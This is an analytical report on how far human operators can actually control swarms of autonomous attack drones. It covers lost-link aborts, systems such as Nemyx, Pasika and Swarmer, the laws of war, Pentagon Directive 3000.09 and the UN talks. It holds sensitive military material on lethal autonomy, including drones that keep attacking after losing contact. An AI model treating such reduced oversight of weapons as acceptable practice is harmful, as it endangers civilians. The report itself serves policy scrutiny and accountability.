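Companies would reveal more about human control by reporting how many separate targets each operator handled, and how long the operator spent on each, than by reporting the size of the swarm. The operator at Camp Blanding had three targets and could have checked each one properly, but the published accounts don't include how long the operator took.

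### What a lost link does to an abort

Meier told Hambling that a drone cut off from every link will still make its "best efforts" to reach the target. He also said that a certified safety system allows the whole swarm to be armed and disarmed at will. A disarm order normally has to reach the drone, so this would work only while the drone still has a link. Hambling does not report how an operator would disarm a drone that no signal can reach. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, repeats the claim about lost communication, but it also repeats a Meier quotation from Hambling's article, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

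Drones that lose their link to the operator may still be linked to each other. Hambling explains that a jammer can block a long link to a distant operator more easily than the short links between neighbouring drones. If one drone is lost, Nemyx also lets another take over its target.

| Links still working | Can the operator abort? | Can drones take over one another's targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator to drones, and between drones | Yes | Yes |
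| Between drones only | No | Yes |
| None | No | No |

The situation in the middle row is the most troubling, and jamming may well produce it. The operator can no longer stop the attack, but the drones can still reorganise it. If one crashes, another can take over its target, even if the operator has since seen a bus pull up there. A drone that still receives the operator's signal might pass an abort order to the rest, but Auterion's public statements do not establish that it would.

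Aborting an attack can be awkward even with a perfect link. Meier described disarming the entire swarm, which prevents another drone from taking over a target that the operator has just called off. But if the bus is at only one of three targets, disarming everything also gives up two attacks that the operator still wants. An operator might hesitate over that and lose time.

### Carrying on or stopping

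One argument for letting a drone carry on after it loses contact is that jamming is common in war. If every drone stopped, an enemy with a jammer could protect everything within its range. The operator has also already approved the target, perhaps only moments earlier. The drone design used at Camp Blanding can fly for about 20 minutes, so an approval given at launch can't become hours old, as it could with a cruise missile. A drone that stops also has to come down somewhere with explosives on board.

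The argument for stopping when the link fails is that the person who authorised the attack did so partly because it could be called off. Without the link, the attack will happen whatever the operator learns next, which is different from what that person authorised. Jamming can also make the drone less dependable. UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused*, a repost of a Defense News report, describes a US trial in Alaska of attack drones from two other makers. One drone repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and eventually crashed into a hill. The other flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire.

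Those drones ran different software, and one of the organisers said it was too early to tell why they had performed badly. The trial still casts doubt on the assumption that a drone operating as well as it can will hit the target the operator chose. It also weakens the case for stopping, because a drone that cannot find its target under jamming may also fail to reach a safe landing place.

Much depends on how far the drone still has to fly. Let p be the chance that a reason to abort appears between the loss of the link and the impact. If stopping harms nobody, carrying on is the better choice only when

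harm of a wrong attack ÷ value of a right one < (1 − p) ÷ p.

The table uses an invented rate, in which a reason to abort appears with a chance of about 1 per cent in each minute.

| Time from lost link to impact | p | Carry on only if a wrong attack is less than this many times as bad as a missed one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.5% | 200 |
| 2 minutes | 2% | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 9.5% | About 10 |

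A commander who thought hitting the bus would be 50 times as bad as missing the launcher would therefore let the drone continue if it was less than about two minutes away, and otherwise want it to stop. Nobody knows the real rate, which would be much higher on a busy road than in an empty field. The calculation also treats each attack separately, so it leaves out the advantage an enemy gains by learning that jamming always works.

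A single rule for every drone that loses its link to the operator looks hard to defend. There is a good case for letting a drone carry on if it is a few seconds from a tank in open country, but a much weaker one if it has just taken off towards a fuel store beside a road. A time limit on unsupervised flight, set before launch, would let the first drone continue and stop the second. The person authorising the attack would also know how long it could continue without supervision.

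### Ukrainian drones that wait

Some Ukrainian systems leave more of the decision until later in the flight. One is Pasika, from Sine Engineering, a Lviv company that also supplied technology for the Camp Blanding test. The Straits Times reports that Pasika drones fly themselves to a set area and circle there until someone instructs them to strike targets that the operator has identified. This is approval control, because a drone keeps circling if the operator does nothing. If the link fails while the drone is waiting, it has no order to attack. Battery life limits how long it can circle.

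Once the operator gives the order, calling it off is again a problem, although the remaining flight is probably short. A Ukrainian National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. He is a better witness than the manufacturer because he uses the system, but he described how well the attacks worked, not how often they went to the wrong place.

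Swarmer, another company founded in Ukraine, has software for a group of one scout drone and two bombers. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attack it automatically. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, says the drones spread out over an area by themselves, and then either human pilots carry out the attacks manually or operators select targets and the drones attack on their own. He says the technology cannot yet be trusted to decide whether a target is relevant. The bombers therefore seem to attack automatically only after a person has selected the target.

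The crew reportedly includes a planner and a navigator as well as the operator, so three people run three drones. The software may still reduce the crew, because flying three drones by hand could require more people. But "one operator" refers only to the person who gives the swarm its orders, so it is a poor guide to how many people the mission needs. Northrop Grumman's operator in the DARPA trials had similar help.

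It is also unclear how far these systems have spread. Fink said Swarmer's technology had been in combat since April 2024, while The Straits Times dates the first reported success of the three-drone group to September 2025. Both could be right if the company first sold software that did less. Swarmer says it has tested up to 25 drones together. In May 2026, Danylo Tsvok, who directs Ukraine's Defense AI Center, told the news agency AFP that drone swarms were still in the test phase. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drones more autonomous, called swarms "completely overrated", although The Straits Times reports that his company is pursuing "massively scalable autonomy".

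A shortage of people gives Ukraine a practical reason to keep trying. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, puts one pilot in charge of a raid by five bombers to save manpower.

*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes another arrangement, which is already used at the front, mainly to deliver cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

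This gives the operator the most control at the stage when an abort matters most. It also limits how quickly the drones can arrive, since one person can fly only one at a time. If the manual stage took three minutes, five drones would need 15 minutes, and the last would wait 12 minutes if they all arrived together. Launching them one after another reduces the wait. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month. That is good evidence that one person can manage the flights, but dropping supplies to one's own side does not test whether that person can recognise an enemy.

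### Ninety-six drones and a line on a map

China claims a much larger number for its Atlas system, up to 96 drones per command vehicle. Nobody has independently verified this. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure fan-out, because a vehicle can hold several people. With four operators on board, for example, each would direct 24 drones.

Whether one person can control 96 drones depends on what "control" means. The DARPA trials suggest that one person could order 96 drones to take off, fly to an area and return. But checking 96 separate targets for 15 seconds each would take that person 24 minutes. The claim of control is plausible if software or a preset list selects the targets, and much less plausible if one person must judge every target during the attack.

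A September 2026 report described a drone that chose its own target within an area that a person had authorised by drawing it on a map. At Camp Blanding, the operator made that choice by clicking. Drawing a boundary can protect a town by keeping the drone away from it, but the software can still mistake something inside the boundary for a target.

A boundary of this kind works best where the operator has good reason to believe that only the enemy is inside it and that this will stay true while the drone is flying. The boundary therefore needs a time limit. Aborting an attack after the software has chosen a target also requires a working link to the drone.

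| System | Who chooses the targets | Who decides the pairing and order | Who can abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemyx at Camp Blanding | Operator | Software | Operator, while the link works |
| Pasika | Operator | Apparently the operator, by instructing the waiting drones | Operator, by withholding the order; unclear afterwards |
| Swarmer | Operator, using the scout | Software, or pilots in manual attacks | Pilots in manual attacks; otherwise unclear |
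| Ukrainian group control, mainly for cargo | Operator marks the destination | Operator, by choosing which drone to take over | Operator, by hand in the final minutes |
| Map-bounded drone | Software, inside the boundary | Software | A person, if there is a working link |
| Atlas | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The first row relies mainly on Auterion's account, and the third on Swarmer's. An army buying either system could get the missing evidence fairly cheaply by running the same exercise 50 times, placing a reason to abort in some runs without warning the operator, and counting how many attacks stopped in time.

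### The Pentagon's single-operator software

In November 2026, the Pentagon reported progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let "a single operator" command "a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles across multiple domains". *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the Pentagon's statement, and *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, from the trade publication ExecutiveGov, gives a matching account.

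The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a competition in January, worth up to $100 million, for software that would turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the organisations running the competition, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also said the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

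Plain language makes orders quicker to give, but it can leave out details that a click on a map would specify. "Hit the launchers by noon and keep clear of the relay station" could mean that the drones must not attack the station, or that they must not fly near it. A human subordinate might ask which was meant, but if software picks the wrong reading without asking, it passes the same mistake to every drone. Showing the commander the chosen targets and forbidden areas before launch would catch many such errors, provided the commander took the time to look.

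The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that two of the selected teams included OpenAI's technology only to translate spoken commands, and that it would not operate the drones, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation, but that SpaceX and xAI were working on the whole project, whose later phases include acquiring and engaging targets. Limiting the AI to translation is worthwhile because a translator has no authority to select a target that nobody mentioned, although it can still turn an order about one building into an order about another.

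Swarm Forge's requirements contain a similar tension. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked companies for swarms that need "minimal operator intervention" yet remain under "meaningful human command". For a trial planned for June 2026, each swarm had to have at least four drones operating at once. A swarm can meet the requirements for both minimal intervention and human command if the human sets tight limits beforehand and the software works within them.

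But the Pentagon also wanted to be able to adjust confidence thresholds and target types during a mission. Suppose a commander approves an attack on any object the software is 95 per cent sure is a launcher, and the threshold later drops to 80 per cent. The drones may now attack objects they would have left alone before. Whoever changes the threshold is in effect changing the authorisation, so that person should have the authority to approve the attack.

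The orchestrator competition may produce the workload evidence that the Camp Blanding accounts lack. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators ran live tests of each entry and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload, and that the Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends. The Los Angeles Times had described a six-month contest, so it appears to have overrun. A lower workload would not by itself mean better supervision. In the MIT experiment, people had less to do when the software armed and fired by itself, but they still let it destroy targets that their superiors had withdrawn.

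## What law and military policy require of the operator

No treaty sets out how people and software should share the decisions in a strike with several weapons, but the laws of war still apply. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

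In the hypothetical strike described at the start, distinction means attacking the fuel store only if it is a military target. Proportionality means weighing the likely harm to people nearby against the military gain. Precautions include finding out who is nearby. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that customary law binds it to the same basic duties.

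### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of the Protocol sets duties that apply before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are lawful. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm as far as feasible. They must not launch the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

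Another clause requires cancelling or suspending an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special legal protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It does not specify who must do this. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty covers only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to call off the attack.

If the operator sees a bus beside the fuel store, realises that the harm would now be excessive and can still turn the drone away, they clearly have a duty to do so. The duty is less clear if the operator is looking elsewhere. In the earlier example of 12 weapons arriving within a minute, the operator could check only four. If the bus stops at one of the other eight targets, the excessive harm never becomes apparent to the operator, so on a narrow reading nobody has broken the rule. On that reading, an army could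 avoid the duty by giving each operator more weapons than one person can watch.

Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation, and planners must consider safer methods. If they could have spread the arrivals over three minutes or added two operators with little military disadvantage, they should have done so. The officer who set the timing may have acted unlawfully even if the operator who missed the bus did not. That officer has a better defence if spreading the arrivals would have let the launchers escape, because whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on military needs.

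Article 57 does not require every weapon to be recallable. Artillery shells are lawful, although nobody can call them back. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas an attack drone may fly for 20 minutes while people move around near its target. A longer flight makes an earlier check less reliable and strengthens the case for choosing a weapon that somebody can still stop.

### One attack or several?

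The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". This definition does not settle where one attack ends and the next begins, so six drones sent against four targets could count as one, four or six attacks.

The principle of distinction requires every target to be lawful, however many others there are. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits bombarding a town in a way that treats several clearly separate military targets in it as one.

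Whether targets are judged separately or together could matter for proportionality. Suppose a commander plans to strike two launchers, a fuel store and a radio relay of little value, and expects five civilian deaths at the relay and none at the other targets. The attack on the relay may well be excessive if judged alone, but five deaths may look acceptable against the value of destroying all four targets. Britain and several other states have declared that they assess military advantage from the attack as a whole, which gives the combined judgement some support. Even so, destroying the relay has to contribute something to the whole attack, because if the strike would succeed without it, the five deaths would bring almost no military advantage.

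The duty to cancel makes more sense when applied to each target separately. Article 57 refers to "the objective" in the singular, and an operator who finds a bus at one target has no legal reason to spare the other three. If the operator can only disarm the whole swarm, the law still requires stopping the unlawful attack, even though this also stops three lawful ones.

### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

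US policy is more specific about design and training. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) binds the department and covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The table lists its main requirements and what they do not settle when one operator oversees many weapons.

| Subject | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What is appropriate, and how long each target deserves |
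| Time and area | Weapons must complete engagements within the period, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend | How many targets or weapons the area may contain |
| Reaching a limit | A weapon that cannot keep within those limits must end the engagement or get operator input before continuing | What happens if 12 weapons ask at once |
| Controls | Operators need clear feedback and clear procedures for switching functions on and off | How quickly an operator must be able to stop one weapon or all of them |
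| Testing | Tests must be realistic, include opponents who adapt and look for unexpected behaviour | Whether tests must measure the operator's workload or missed aborts |
| Training | The services must certify operators and teach them the system's limits | How many weapons an operator must handle in training |

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. That is reasonable, since a crew facing a ballistic missile cannot deliberate as long as a commander planning a raid. But an operator who spends five seconds on each target could then meet the standard or fail it, depending on who applies it.

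The rule on reaching a limit is firmer. If a weapon needs operator input and the operator does not respond, it may not continue the attack, just as under approval control. However, the rule applies only when the weapon cannot keep within the limits. A bus arriving at the fuel store would not trigger the rule unless someone had set a limit that covered the bus and the weapon could detect the bus.

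The directive also requires extra scrutiny for some weapons, depending on who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Software may prioritize the selected targets and decide when to fire.

By these definitions, the strike on four listed targets is semi-autonomous even if software does all the sequencing. A weapon that a person can authorise to attack any launcher in an area is autonomous. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The number of weapons per operator doesn't affect the classification, so one person could send a hundred drones against a hundred listed targets without the drones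 needing those approvals.

The definition of operator-supervised autonomous weapons comes closer to setting a practical limit on numbers. Operators must be able to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If 12 weapons reach their targets faster than one person can stop them, the arrangement does not seem to meet the definition. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must also verify before fielding that the controls and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. A strict reviewer could insist on a demonstration with all 12 weapons, although the text does not require one.

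Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. The directive leaves officials a lot of discretion, since the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but another clause requires a legal review of each weapon.

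The Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the projects after deployment. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and not all the projects were weapons. But the directive also requires monitoring, so those three answers are worrying. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

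### After a lost link

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) barred weapons from selecting new targets after losing their communications link. The 2023 version has no matching clause. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The definitions preserve some of the old protection. A drone designed to choose a new target after losing its link would not be semi-autonomous, so it would normally need the senior review. But officials use this definition to classify weapons, and it does not give engineers a direct rule about what a weapon must not do, as the old policy did.

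Neither version of the directive requires a drone to stop when its link fails. A drone that continues towards the target its operator chose, as Auterion's chief executive described, could comply with both. Letting another drone take over that target could also comply, because an operator selected the target. The directive does not address what happens if the operator has changed their mind but cannot tell the drones.

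### The version in force in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering a new version of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the defence secretary had 90 days to issue it, which put the deadline at 3 September, and must then review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is probably still in force in December 2026, though this is unconfirmed.

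In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS wants the definition to cover the entire chain of systems that leads to an attack, not only the weapon. That would suit cases where one operator oversees many weapons, because the software that proposes targets can mislead the operator before any drone takes off.

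Congress may put part of the policy into law, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the Senate's version. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill mentions human judgment but doesn't detail what it would involve. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. Those reports could matter more than the wording on judgment if they also covered mistakes that operators stopped in time.

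### The UN talks after the November 2026 conference

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

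According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Decisions require consensus among the 128 member states, so any one of them can block a treaty. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections over procedure forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings.

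The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. That is more states than belong to the convention, so supporters could negotiate elsewhere. But a treaty without the main military powers would not bind many of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

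The United States and Russia have long argued, with some justification, that existing law is enough, since Article 57 already requires precautions whatever the weapon. But its terms "feasible" and "becomes apparent" are hard to interpret when one operator oversees 12 weapons, and a new instrument could clarify what they mean in that case.

Before the conference, the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument. News reports from Geneva focus on the instrument's legal status, so the group's earlier papers are a better guide to the likely wording on human control. In a 2021 summary quoted by Puscas, the group's chair wrote that a human must exercise judgment over the operational context, including through limits on a weapon's tasks, target profiles, time and area of operation, "applied in individual attacks". The summary also refers to the required interaction between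 human and weapon.

That passage does not specify how many weapons may be used or require a way to deactivate them. A report the group adopted by consensus in 2023 also refers to limiting the scale of a weapon's operation where necessary, which could include limiting the number of weapons. Neither paper defines an individual attack, so one set of limits could cover a wave of a hundred drones if the wave counts as one attack.

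Another disagreement is over when the human has to be involved. A 2019 guiding principle allows human–machine interaction to take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. A state could therefore cite careful design and testing as part of its human control, even if the operator has little time during the attack.

### No limit on weapons per operator

None of these rules sets a maximum number of weapons per operator, and other official standards are similarly general. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the American standard is "judgement", NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Britain's is "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement that suits the context. Article 36, a campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013.

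A fixed limit on the number of weapons per operator would be easy to check, but the operator's workload depends more on how many targets need judging, and how close together, than on how many weapons there are. The same limit would also suit some interfaces better than others.

A limit on how many targets can need a final check at once would follow the workload more closely. In the 12-weapon example, it would allow no more than four arrivals a minute per operator. Commanders could then space out the attacks or add operators. The limit would apply even in open desert, where a final check adds little. An army could relax it for defined places, but someone would have to be sure that nobody lives there.

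### Has air defence lowered the standard?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that armed forces have already accepted a weak form of human control without openly deciding to. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined human–machine interaction in four that were involved in disasters, including the shootdowns of three civilian airliners and the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns. They argue that as software took over more tasks, operators moved from actively controlling these weapons to passively supervising them.

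Some researchers call the control that operators still have over air-defence systems meaningless in two senses. They argue that the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate properly, and that each new task given to the software reduces what people understand by human control. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, so practices that seem normal in operating them could influence what states accept for other weapons. This could undermine the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons before diplomats agree on any text.

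Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation well enough, and be able to question the system's decisions instead of trusting it too much. They should also be able to abort an attack. Good training could help an operator with 12 weapons meet the first condition, but the operator could not meet the second for the eight weapons that nobody can check in the last minute. Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, so in their view careful design beforehand would not make up for failing the second condition.

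Directive 3000.09 partly supports the argument for operator supervision. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed craft against sudden or massed attacks. The Pentagon has thus accepted this weaker form of control in writing for air defence. But the exemption covers defence against objects such as missiles and aircraft, not attacks on people, and similar exemptions are also narrow. The directive therefore seems to make an exception for defence rather than set a new standard for every weapon.

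The main reply to Bode and Watts is that the need for speed leaves no alternative. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that involving a person in an interception delays it and makes it less likely to succeed. This argument is convincing when a ballistic missile is heading for a city.

The argument that crews have no alternative to automatic mode is less convincing for slower targets. Brookings reports that by about 2020, the US Army allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, which shows that human control can also increase. However, crews still typically used automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. Patriot's software had classified the British Tornado shot down in 2003 as an anti-radiation missile, so this change might not have saved its crew.

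The speed argument is weaker still for planned strikes. Brookings also cites Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who suggests letting uncrewed systems accept more risk to themselves, for example by moving closer to confirm a threat before firing. A drone has no crew to protect, so it can wait longer than an air-defense battery with people in the path of an incoming missile.

Bode and Watts chose cases in which control failed, so their report can't show how often operators of these systems prevented mistakes. Widespread use also doesn't prove that states consider the practice acceptable for attack drones. A recent change in US doctrine gives their warning more weight. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting guidance approved in April 2026. The guidance describes a future move from systems in which a human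 initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But the guidance applies to military targeting in general, well beyond missile defence, and gives speed as a reason for the move.

### Who answers for a wrong attack?

When a supervised system fails, its operator may get most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot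 disconnected and the pilots suddenly faced a confusing situation.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies the idea to people who work with drone swarms, mainly in disaster response. Longo warns that blame tends to fall on the operator unless the organisation explicitly assigns responsibility to each role. Records and prompts can make this worse, because they may show that someone had formal control even when that person had no practical chance to use it. In the 12-weapon strike, a log might record that the operator had 30 seconds to veto an attack and did nothing. A fairer and equally accurate log would record that 11 other weapons were in the air at the time.

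The friendly-fire cases partly support Elish's argument. An Army board wanted a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director, but on the Gettysburg most of the blame went to the captain rather than to the sailors at the screens. Blame does not always fall on the most junior person, and there are too few cases here to show how often it does.

Command responsibility is the usual reply to the worry that nobody above the operator will answer for a mistake. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their control if the commander knew about the crimes, or had reason to know in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

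Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. An operator who honestly fails to notice a bus carrying civilians has probably not committed one, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. A drone is not a subordinate, so if the operator has committed no crime, the commander is not liable under this rule.

Commanders' own duties under Article 57 are a better basis for holding them responsible, because no one has to prove that the operator committed a crime. A commander who gives one operator 12 weapons, with arrivals too close together to check, has chosen that method and must have taken feasible precautions in doing so. A breach of Article 57 isn't automatically a war crime, but an army can still discipline the commander. The state is also responsible for what its forces do and may owe compensation.

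According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 makes commanders at every level personally accountable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance by AI. The article does not describe a new rule on who is accountable when a drone attacks the wrong target.

Developers may have known about a weapon's weaknesses long before anyone used it. Directive 3000.09 keeps Defense Department staff responsible for developing and using AI, but it does not set out a company's liability. US courts often protect military contractors from lawsuits over design faults. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, that protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company could lose that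 protection if its own tests showed that operators missed many aborts when overseeing 12 drones and it kept this from the army.
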